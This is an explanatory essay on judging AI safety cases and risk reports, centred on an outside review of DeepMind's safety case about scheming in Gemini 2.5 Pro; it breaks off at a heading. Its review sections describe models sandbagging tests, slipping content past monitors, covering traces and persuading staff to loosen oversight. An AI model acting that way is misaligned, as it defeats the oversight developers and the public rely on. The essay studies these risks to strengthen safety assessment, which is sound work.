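# Judging whether AI safety cases and risk reports are fit to support decisions

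## What safety cases and AI risk reports are, and the decisions they serve

A safety case is a written, step-by-step argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft for decades. Developers of the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier AI, have begun to write safety cases or similar documents before they train a model further or release it. Some also publish risk reports, which are periodic assessments of the risks of their models. People use these documents to make decisions, and judging whether one is good enough requires knowing which decision it is meant to support.

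### Claim, evidence and argument

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, writing for the UK's AI Security Institute (a government body that studies advanced AI), divide a safety case into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument linking the two (*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) counts four components because it lists scope separately. Scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running. Treating scope as part of the claim is simpler, because "the model is safe" means very little without specifying for whom, where and for how long.

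In an invented example, a company wants its own engineers to use a new coding model, M, but worries that M might slip harmful changes into the company's software. The top-level claim, the single statement that the safety case has to establish, is "Over the next six months, with only our engineers using M, harmful changes written by M are very unlikely to reach our live software unnoticed." For evidence, a red team (people whose job is to attack the system) had M write 200 deliberately harmful changes, and the company's monitoring software and human reviewers caught all 200. The argument from that test to the claim needs three premises: every change M writes goes through the same monitoring and review, the 200 test changes were at least as hard to spot as anything M would write unprompted, and neither M nor the reviewing will change much in six months.

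Any of those steps can fail even if the test result is correct. If M writes clumsier sabotage on request than it would on its own initiative, 200 out of 200 is weak evidence about unprompted sabotage. Safety engineers call a specific reason for doubt like this a defeater. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and examining safety cases, requires writers to look for defeaters.

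The argument also distinguishes a safety case from a collection of test results. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case concerns outcomes, and that its reader should presume the system is unsafe until convinced by the argument. A truthful report from the company in the example that it had tested M with the best available methods would therefore not be enough to make a safety case.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts safety arguments into four types: inability (the system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions), control (it could not cause one given the restrictions in place), trustworthiness (it could cause one but reliably behaves as intended) and deference (credible AI advisers judge it safe). The case for M is a control argument. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models grew more capable, and thought the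 paper's main templates for a trustworthiness argument would probably need fundamental research advances before developers could use them.

Researchers at the AI Security Institute concede that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases" for frontier AI. In September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and doubted how far developers could match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. Most of the documents available today are therefore partial safety cases.

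### Where safety cases come from

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Until then, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had meant following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that rules gave developers no reason to think about the safety of the whole system. The safety case made developers responsible for doing so. It spread to defence, aerospace, healthcare and self-driving cars, and in several hazardous industries a regulator must approve one before it licenses a facility. Buhl and colleagues found that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective but that there is little empirical evidence either way. Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry into the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft sharply criticised the practice and proposed "risk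 cases" instead. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for the failure in which a document rubber-stamps a decision somebody has already made.

### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for assessing and reducing the risks of all its frontier models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, traces the idea to its own work in 2023 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one that September, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by a research centre on AI governance, counts eleven other companies that have followed. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At a "Critical" threshold it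 requires safeguards during development as well, whatever its plans for release. (For legal requirements in California and the EU, OpenAI (2026) publishes a separate governance framework.)

To make a safety case, a developer must justify its framework as well as follow it. This means explaining why a model below the chosen thresholds is safe enough to deploy as proposed.

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing what the model can do and how it behaved in tests. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that risk reports overlap with system cards, but risk reports are produced on a schedule and end in an overall judgement. The policy commits Anthropic to one every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly deployed at a given date, plus any internal model whose risks from misalignment (aims or behaviour its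 developer did not intend) or automated research significantly exceed those in an earlier report. For each threat, Anthropic sets out the evidence, the safeguards and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards and that someone must explicitly accept. It then explains whether it believes the benefits justify that risk.

Parts of a risk report can come close to being a safety case. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a core argument and eight numbered claims. The first claim is that "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Another is about the argument itself, that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

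| Document | What it covers | When it appears | Who writes it | Who reviews it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | One system in one stated setting | Before a particular decision, with later updates | The developer | An internal team, a red team or an outside body; in some industries a regulator | Whoever takes the decision |
| Risk report | A developer's main models at one date | Every three to six months at Anthropic | The developer's own experts | Colleagues, and sometimes outside organisations | Executives, the board, staff, the public |
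| System card | One model, or a few related ones | With the model's release | The developer | No fixed reviewer; outside testers sometimes contribute results | Users, researchers, the public |
| Safety framework | All of a developer's frontier models | In force continuously, with revisions | The developer | The board, at Anthropic | Staff who apply it, governments, the public |

### The decisions at stake

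OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. With the changes that developers make to safeguards along the way, that gives four decisions for which someone might need a safety case or risk report:

- Whether to start or continue a training run. OpenAI now thinks that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The company has itself held back its largest planned run while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.
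- Whether to let staff use the model inside the company. This can look like a minor step, but a model that helps to build and test its successors has opportunities for sabotage that an ordinary customer's chatbot lacks.
- Whether to release the model to the public. OpenAI held back GPT‑6.1 Astra at this point because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.
- Whether to ease or add safeguards. When somebody posts a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's restrictions) on social media, the response team can go back to the safety case and check whether it already allowed for such an attack. A team that wants to loosen a filter has to ask which steps of the argument depended on the filter.

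Safety cases and risk reports may also come to inform the earlier decision of whether to build a more powerful system. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers show sufficient safeguards before building such systems, Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

The developer's own leadership makes most of these decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and a separate oversight trust. The board and the trust must both approve the report if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other developers' models. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and leaders accept or reject the recommendations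 under the oversight of a board committee. For training runs, OpenAI wants several senior managers to review the safety case, each with the power to stop the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the September guidelines.

Periodic risk reports are poorly timed for these decisions. Anthropic can put a model into internal use between two reports, and under its policy it then assesses in the next report whether that decision was reasonable. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. A reader may therefore see the justification weeks after internal use began, when it can still inform a decision to continue but is too late for the decision to start.

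Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that writers on AI safety cases concentrate on deployment. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of choices engineers made throughout its development, and passing the final tests is only one part of the argument for its safety. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs partly address this objection.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A reader of a safety case can ask whether its conclusion is true, whether the document supports that conclusion, and whether the support is enough for the decision being made, and the answers can differ.

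M may in fact be harmless even if the company argued for it badly, say by testing ten changes and guessing at the rest. Careful tests and a sensible argument can also lead to a false conclusion if M recognised the test and held back its better sabotage. Reviewers can directly judge how well the evidence and argument support the conclusion, but they usually learn whether it was true much later, if at all.

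In November 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A news story could defensibly have reported that METR agreed with Anthropic or that it disagreed, depending on which of these two questions the story covered.

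Even if the support for M is as good as it looks, reviewers who caught all 200 of 200 harmful changes could still miss others. A standard rule of thumb for tests with no failures (divide three by the number of trials) gives 95% confidence that they miss fewer than about 1.5% of such changes. That is probably good enough for an internal billing tool, where engineers can undo a bad change the same afternoon, but probably not for the software that protects M's weights (the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run elsewhere), where a single miss might be impossible to reverse.

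The highest tolerable probability of a harm depends on how severe the harm is. Let *p* be the probability that going ahead causes the harm, *L* the loss if it does, and *B* the benefit of going ahead. Going ahead is worth it only if *p* × *L* is smaller than *B*, so the highest tolerable probability is *B*/*L*. If the loss is a thousand times greater and the benefit stays the same, the decision-maker can tolerate only a thousandth of the probability, and needs evidence strong enough to show that *p* is that low. The formula is crude, and many people would want a wider margin than it gives when nobody could recover from the harm.

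Aviation authorities apply the same idea with a risk matrix, a grid in which more severe outcomes have lower acceptable likelihoods, and Clymer and colleagues recommend using one for AI. The right thresholds are unsettled. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe during one period of deployment. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people as already unacceptable. Over a one-year deployment, these figures differ by a factor of ten thousand, though the harms could be similar in size. Both figures are only illustrations, but a safety case that meets the first could still fail the second.

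### Who does the sum

If a developer releases a model, it receives much of *B*, as revenue and a stronger position against rivals, while much of *L* would fall on other people. A developer that counted only its own gains and losses would therefore accept a higher *p* than the public would, which creates a conflict of interest when it judges its own product. Even an honest developer can be affected, because it chooses which tests to run, when to stop looking for problems and how to word the result, and each choice can be slightly biased towards the answer it needs.

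AI companies face commercial pressure. In September 2026, OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing its most capable models when it argued for common standards. Two months later, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, while details about AI and its risks still came mainly from the companies, as Scripps News noted in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

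The developer knows far more about the system than anyone else, which is a decent argument for letting it write the document anyway. The usual remedy is to have someone else check the work. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish their conclusions. Its policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company. Review alone does not remove the problem. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under earlier terms. They saw only the internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it did not and redacted nothing. Reviewers can also miss what the writer left out, which Clymer and colleagues attribute to the standard practice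 of having one party propose and another assess.

Planning law in many countries divides the work in a similar way. In an environmental impact report, the developer of a project such as a dam or a motorway describes the project's likely significant effects on the environment and the measures that would avoid or reduce them. A public body, called the competent authority, must by law examine the report and take it into account before granting or refusing consent.

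## Checking the claim, the scope and the argument

Outsiders can examine an AI safety case without any such legal duty, as long as the developer publishes it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed one from Google DeepMind in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They checked the document's purpose and scope before its argument, which can save a lot of work. They found such basic gaps early on that, if they had been in closer contact with the developer, they might have sent the document back at once and asked for the missing material.

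### DeepMind's safety case and its reviewers

Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published the safety case in 2025. It covers the company's internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro and addresses scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had two abilities. It would need the stealth of the most skilled humans, meaning that it could act without its overseers noticing, and at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it knew enough about its circumstances to exploit them. DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for both abilities and concluded that it was not good enough at them.

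The argument is that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, that the model lacks at least one of them, and that severe harm therefore cannot happen. This is logically valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the premises.

The reviewers found DeepMind's safety case more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model, both about its structure and about some of its weak points, and they commended DeepMind for making the tests public. They would have found less to criticize in a vaguer document, so the number of faults they found is a poor way to compare this safety case with others.

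The six reviewers had backgrounds in system safety, AI governance, machine learning and evaluations, though some had not worked on safety cases before. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, which adds up to roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top-level claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end, but there was little other contact. The reviewers first read the document separately and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody's opinion would sway the others. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, co-invented Assurance 2.0, the method they used, so the review is better evidence about DeepMind's document than about the merits of the method.

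### The decision

An adequate safety case names the decision it is meant to support and makes clear whether it is a justification for deployment, a sketch of a method or a piece of research.

The reviewers could not tell which of these DeepMind had written. DeepMind cited the safety case in the model card (a short public description of a model) for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that it played some part in the release. But in a later version of its safety framework, DeepMind called its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers' lists of DeepMind's possible reasons for publishing the document included supporting a deployment decision, setting an industry standard and preventing regulation.

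They chose to judge DeepMind's document by the standard for a deployment decision. That is a sensible way to find out whether the document could support one, but their verdict holds only if that standard applies. If DeepMind was writing a research paper, it had no particular reason to include, for example, a hazard log (a running record of the ways a system could cause harm and what engineers have done about each). Anyone who relied on the paper to deploy a model would then be the one making the mistake.

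A reader also needs to know how much of the total risk the document covers. DeepMind's framework deals separately with misuse, automated AI research and misalignment. A case where someone misuses a model that is also scheming does not fit within any one of these categories, and the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind meant to cover it.

### The property

The property is what the developer claims is true of the system, in this case that it could not cause severe harm. A good definition lets a reader decide whether a given event would count as severe harm.

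DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper, its researchers described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, excluded an ordinary self-driving car crash, and left the exact threshold for society to decide. A company has some reason not to decide by itself how much harm the public should tolerate, but the reviewers argue that nobody can check the claim until someone sets the scale, so DeepMind should at least say which scale it used.

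The reviewers set their own threshold for severe harm, based partly on British government guidance. It is a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also cite New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, which by their account sets the threshold at death or severe injury to more than 50 people. An accident that killed 70 people would be catastrophic under the New York law but not severe under the reviewers' definition, and DeepMind's document gives no basis for choosing between them.

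Feakins and colleagues raise a related problem about what counts as a hazard. If a developer trains a model towards a goal that differs slightly from the one it intended, safety engineers would already call that a hazard. Some writers on AI safety cases, however, count only outcomes that kill thousands of people or cost billions of dollars. Feakins and colleagues ask at what point the faulty goal becomes a hazard under this narrower definition, and who decides.

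The wording of a claim can also change between the text and the diagram of the argument. In its abstract, DeepMind describes the models as "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming. The diagram's claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which drops both the hedge and the restriction to scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had deliberately made the claim this broad because it assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The evidence, however, is about scheming. A reader who sees only the diagram would get a much stronger assurance than DeepMind had argued for.

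### The system and its environment

"The model" can mean the trained network alone, or the network together with its memory, its tools, the software that lets it act in several steps, the monitors that watch it and the people who approve its work. An adequate safety case lists these parts and matches the evidence to them.

Because DeepMind provided no such description, the reviewers drew up their own, with eleven components. They say DeepMind's tests mainly covered one of these, the trained network. This matters because the other components can supply an ability the network lacks. For example, a model that can't work out how a company's servers are arranged doesn't need to if an engineer pastes the layout into its instructions.

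Safety engineers have long warned against defining the scope of an assessment too narrowly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software on its own, because the same software can be safe in one aircraft and dangerous in another. They also claim that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check that a system met its safety requirements. They say the requirements themselves were wrong, usually because engineers had misjudged the hazards or the system's surroundings. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, engineers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. If AI is at all similar, a reviewer who spends all their time on test results could miss the errors in the requirements that are more likely to cause accidents.

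The environment is everything the system can affect. A reader needs to know which teams will use the model, for which tasks and with what access, and who can stop it. DeepMind specified only "internal deployment". The reviewers did not know whether this meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search.

The answer determines how rigorous the safety case has to be. The reviewers borrowed a car-industry scheme that combines the severity of a possible harm, how exposed people are to it and how easily someone could control it once it started. Severity was high by DeepMind's account. Exposure depended on the meaning of "internal", and controllability was doubtful because the worry was about a model that hides what it is doing. The reviewers concluded that the decision was highly critical and that the safety case was not rigorous enough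 for it.

A reviewer should also independently work out how the system could cause harm in its environment, then compare those routes with the developer's list. Barrett and colleagues found routes to harm that need neither of the two abilities DeepMind tested. In one of their scenarios, an engineer gives a coding assistant too much access, a colleague approves a plausible change, and the change brings down services for hospitals and airlines. DeepMind's argument doesn't cover this scenario because it involves no scheming, but the claim in its diagram does.

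### The period of validity

A safety case needs an expiry date and a list of events that would end it sooner, such as a new version of the model, new tools, a wider group of users or a serious incident. If M, the invented coding model, were updated in the third week of its six months, the argument for it would no longer apply, even if the original test was good.

DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for about four months for the immediate successors of the models it had tested. The reviewers objected that it had not tied this period to anything measurable. They also noted that DeepMind was presumably working to improve several abilities that its argument required the models to lack, since planning, understanding people and awareness of one's circumstances all make an AI model more useful. A fixed period of four months is reliable only if the company forecasts its own progress accurately.

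With all these gaps filled, the top-level claim might look like this (the details are invented): "Until 31 August, version 3 of this model, which 400 DeepMind researchers use without access to live Google services, has less than a one-in-a-million chance of covertly causing an incident that costs over $1 billion or kills over 100 people." This version is clumsy and much harder to support than the original, but a reviewer could say what evidence would count against it.

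### The logic of each step

Once the claim is clear, the reviewer can check whether the argument supports it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a safety case as a tree with the top-level claim at the root. Each larger claim rests on smaller ones, and evidence supports the smallest. In most safety cases, the smaller claims only make the larger one likely. *Assurance 2.0* calls for deductive steps, in which the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are.

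This usually requires an extra premise, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a side claim. The argument for M already has three premises that link the test to safety in use. To make the step deductive, the company would have to add that there is no other way in which the test could mislead. Anyone asked to defend that side claim will soon find a gap that was easy to miss in the looser version. The human reviewers may have read more carefully than usual if they knew a test was under way.

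A deductive argument still has uncertain premises, and the uncertainty accumulates. If the test result and the three premises for M are independent and each 95% likely to be true, the probability that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. A more cautious rule subtracts the total doubt (four times 5%) from 100%, which leaves at least 80%. With twenty such premises, multiplying the probabilities gives only 36%. This arithmetic is more useful for finding the weakest premise than for certifying the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer to rate claims as low, medium or high, and they have good reason to be wary of false precision. They cite a study by Graydon and Holloway of twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument, all of which could give implausible results.

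Barrett and colleagues found several kinds of flaw in DeepMind's argument. DeepMind often attached evidence to a claim without explaining how the evidence supported it. It said that "threat modelling and examples" supported its premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. DeepMind also claimed expert consensus that severe harm requires situational awareness, but one of the two sources it cited also describes alignment failures that require no situational awareness.

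The reviewers also questioned the "or" in DeepMind's argument. If severe harm requires both abilities, DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one of them, and evidence on both provides a useful backup. But the reviewers thought either ability might be enough by itself. A stealthy model could be given the information it needed, and a model without stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. In that case DeepMind would have to show that the model lacked both abilities, and the reviewers recommended changing the argument accordingly.

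They also noted, without pursuing the point, that DeepMind called this an inability argument although it partly depends on control. A model needs exceptional stealth only if someone is monitoring it closely, so a reader has to check how good the monitoring is as well as how capable the model is.

Safety cases from established safety-critical fields can contain invalid reasoning, just as those for AI can. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2005), Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases and found a significant number of fallacies, which followed common themes. They classified these fallacies to help developers and regulators spot them. Three safety cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is across industry.

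### The search for defeaters

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson suggested that reviewers should try to show that the system is not safe. Barrett and colleagues took this approach to counter the authors' confirmation bias, the tendency to read information as support for what they already believe. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that diligent outside reviewers are a good defence, but note that they usually arrive late and review only occasionally. Assurance 2.0 therefore requires authors to look for defeaters as they write.

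A defeater can undercut a claim by showing that the evidence does not support it, or rebut the claim with evidence that it is false. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of undercutting in which engineers have checked their testing software only on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since, the check does not show that the software works for the new ones, even though it may work perfectly.

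The reviewers cited two incidents to rebut DeepMind's premise about human oversight. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single change got past ordinary controls without anyone needing to be stealthy.

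Knight Capital is a weak example because its loss was less than half of the $1 billion the reviewers had chosen as the threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike loss was well above that. Sabotage can look just like an honest mistake, and the same controls would have to stop it. This weakens the objection that both incidents were accidents and that controls which miss an honest mistake might catch a saboteur. The CrowdStrike case refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it, but it doesn't show how much stealth a deliberate attacker would need.

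To search systematically, two of the reviewers each took one branch of the argument, questioned every element in it and then criticised each other's findings. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, argue that such searches normally have too little structure, and offer seven broad categories of defeater, drawn from real cases, as a starting point. These categories are a useful prompt, but a reviewer who considers nothing else will miss whatever is new about the system.

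Barrett and colleagues' list for DeepMind contains twenty defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already pointed out. For example, it had noted that AI systems can act faster than people can check, and that economic pressure might lead a company to oversee them less strictly than it oversees its staff. DeepMind deserves credit for raising these points, but its response to them is a problem. It called them important but said its conclusion should hold in the near future anyway.

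Assurance 2.0 goes further and requires "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts will always be left over, but the authors must examine each one and consciously decide how to handle it. They can show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system, narrow the claim or accept the residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby's later paper, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), treats residual risk as one of four ways to judge confidence, alongside logical soundness, probability and the results of challenging the case.

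Feakins and colleagues describe an engineering practice in which a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. British regulators expect risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the owner stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. DeepMind neither estimated the risk from its ten defeaters nor explained why it was acceptable, so a decision-maker would have had no defined level of risk to accept.

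### The counter-case

A list of defeaters can leave a reader unsure which ones matter. In a counter-case, the reviewer organizes them into an argument that the safety case fails to justify its conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team do this, because its different viewpoint may reveal unexpected problems. They warn that a team working without reference to the original argument may raise irrelevant objections. It is sensible to start by examining each claim in the safety case for possible defeaters.

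Barrett and colleagues wrote three counter-cases against DeepMind's safety case. None of them tries to show that severe harm will occur.

**The tests are not enough to support the conclusion.** A model might deliberately underperform in a test (known as sandbagging), and DeepMind did not rule this out. The claim is also about what the model is able to do, while the tests show what it did on particular occasions. The reviewers judged that the results only weakly support claims about real use. Their broadest objection is that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, and no known method can establish that by testing a system whose inner workings nobody understands.

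This last objection may be too broad. If no amount of behavioural testing could ever be enough, the objection applies equally to careful and careless safety cases, so it does not help a decision-maker judge which to trust. The reviewers do suggest combining tests with other kinds of evidence. But they also list the lack of a "proof" that the model was not sandbagging as one of the gaps in the safety case, and it is hard to see how any developer could provide one at present.

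**Human oversight may be weaker than DeepMind assumes.** An AI system can work faster than an employee and produce more than anyone can read. Many copies can make the same mistake at once. Human reviewers get tired, come to trust the machine and can be manipulated. In DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. This is probably the most useful of the three counter-cases, because DeepMind could answer much of it with facts it already has or could collect: who reviews the model's work, how often they miss planted errors, and how quickly they can shut the model down.

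**A company has to provide more than test results for the finished model.** It also has to show that it controls changes to the model after testing, protects the testing software from tampering, gives someone the authority to stop a deployment and employs competent people. Aviation and nuclear regulators would routinely expect this. Without control over changes, good results for one version of a model are weak evidence about the slightly different version that staff are using a month later.

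A safety case needs every essential step to hold, so a counter-case can succeed with one strong defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to computer security, where an attacker has to find only one way in. A determined reviewer can therefore write a counter-case against almost any AI safety case, and the existence of one is only weak evidence against the safety case. The decision-maker has to ask how much the safety case's conclusion would change if the counter-case's best objection were right.

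### Are AI safety cases built on the wrong model?

Feakins and colleagues share the concern about relying on the finished product, and they think it applies to the whole literature on AI safety cases. Researchers in this field justify the method by pointing to its record in nuclear power, aviation and other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that researchers can't cite that record as support if they leave out the techniques those industries use.

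Feakins and colleagues question several approaches to AI safety cases. In one template, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute support a claim about cyberattacks directly with evidence and no argument in between, much as DeepMind did. Clymer and colleagues propose that some arguments could eventually become fixed standards, although safety engineers adopted safety cases to get away from fixed rules. Other researchers write about a separate safety case for the first stage of training, which could hide how one stage affects another. They also imply that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think the reverse is more plausible, because a powerful and poorly understood system depends more on the people around it.

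Feakins and colleagues' complaint about risk cases is less convincing. Clymer and colleagues recommend that a reviewer consider a case that the system is dangerous alongside the case that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, which were meant to replace safety cases anyway. But Bloomfield and Rushby, who are safety engineers themselves, recommend counter-cases for much the same purpose, and Barrett and colleagues got useful results from them. The practice of arguing the other side seems worth keeping, whatever the history of the name.

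One can also defend AI safety cases without relying on the record of safety cases in other industries. Setting out the argument for DeepMind's claim let outsiders see its weak premises, which would be valuable even if no other industry had ever used safety cases. This defence supports only the use of structured arguments to invite criticism. It gives a decision-maker no reason to assume that an AI safety case provides as much assurance as one for an aircraft.

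Another critic, Ryan Greenblatt, thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues respond that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. Their alternative starts with a list of hazards and follows each one through development, deployment and later monitoring, recording what the developer did about it and who accepted the remaining risk.

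The illustration by Feakins and colleagues shows how hard this is. Its top-level claim is that a "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact", which does not specify a system, setting or period, and it covers only two hazards. That is reasonable for a demonstration of structure, but Barrett and colleagues would presumably reject it at the first few steps. Feakins and colleagues also expect many of the quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier models.

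In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the developer of a general-purpose model often cannot describe the environment it will be used in or list the hazards, because other companies will build the model into products that do not exist yet. They conclude that those companies have to do this part of the analysis. That is a reasonable excuse for being vague about a public release, but not about internal deployment, where the developer chooses the users, the tools and the oversight and could write them down.

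## Weighing the evidence behind a safety claim

Once a developer has written down who will use a model, with which tools and under whose oversight, a reviewer can judge how strongly the evidence supports the safety claim. Most evidence for frontier AI comes from evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. These tests usually measure something smaller and safer than the behaviour people worry about. For example, to assess the risk of Gemini 2.5 Pro sabotaging Google, DeepMind set it tasks such as finding a chance to do something subversive and then deleting the traces. DeepMind inferred from the model's failures that it was not stealthy enough to cause severe harm.

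### From a test result to real use

Barrett and colleagues examined three parts of that inference separately: proxy validity, robustness and transfer.

Proxy validity is how well a test measures the capability or tendency that the claim is about. The reviewers thought two of DeepMind's five stealth tests provided most of the useful evidence. One was the cover-up task, and the other required the model to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system would miss it. They gave less weight to a long strategic task, because a model could fail it through bad planning and still be stealthy. A test in which the model tried to sway a person's decision measured persuasion more than stealth.

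Robustness, which the reviewers call benchmark performance, is whether the model really did badly on the test and would do so again. It depends on the number of runs, the pass mark and the comparison group. DeepMind compared the model with people, but acknowledged that its human results were very few and noisy. It also described its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary".

Transfer is how far a test result supports a claim about the deployed model, which may have more tools, a longer memory and months to work. DeepMind tested situational awareness mainly by running the model as an agent on a Linux computer, usually for a single session. A model could fail every one of these tests and still piece together its circumstances over many sessions from logs or stored notes.

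The same questions apply to M, the invented coding model whose 200 harmful changes were all caught by human reviewers. Is sabotage that M writes on request a good stand-in for sabotage it would write unprompted? Would a different group of reviewers catch all 200? Would reviewers do as well on a Friday afternoon with thirty other changes waiting? The company could repeat its test a thousand times with different reviewers and get a very robust result without learning anything about the first or third question.

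### How the reviewers graded DeepMind's evidence

For each claim, Barrett and colleagues asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They used five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

| Question | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy validity: do the tasks reflect the ability? | Moderate | Weak |
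| Robustness: did the model do badly on the tasks? | Moderate | Moderate |
| Transfer: does the model lack the ability in real use? | Weak | Weak |

The evidence therefore moderately supports the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks or reliably show the particular kind of awareness DeepMind measured. It only weakly supports the broad claims that the model lacks these abilities in deployment, and DeepMind's top-level claim depends on at least one of those broad claims.

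The reviewers gave no numerical estimates in their main text. Any probabilities would have been highly subjective, and the tests overlapped too much to count as separate pieces of evidence. The main disagreements were also about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether their results would apply in deployment. More precise arithmetic would not settle either question.

Two members of the team did the grading. They found the exercise valuable because it forced them to look at the evidence from several angles, but they said its outputs "were not directly useful". The team recommends it to other reviewers if they have time. This lukewarm endorsement seems right, because a decision-maker can do more with the finding that two of five tests provide most of the support for a claim than with the word "moderate".

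The grades are not very stable. Two of the stealth tests provide little evidence either way in one part of the paper but are weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in another. An experiment in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) suggests that such inconsistency is normal. Thirty-one master's students rated steps in arguments on a five-point scale, and when a student rated the same step twice, the ratings typically differed by between 0.6 and 1.0 of a point. Moderate and weak are one point apart. DeepMind's reviewers had more experience than the students and spent longer on the task, but a reader should still treat neighbouring grades as hard to tell apart.

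### The likelihood ratio

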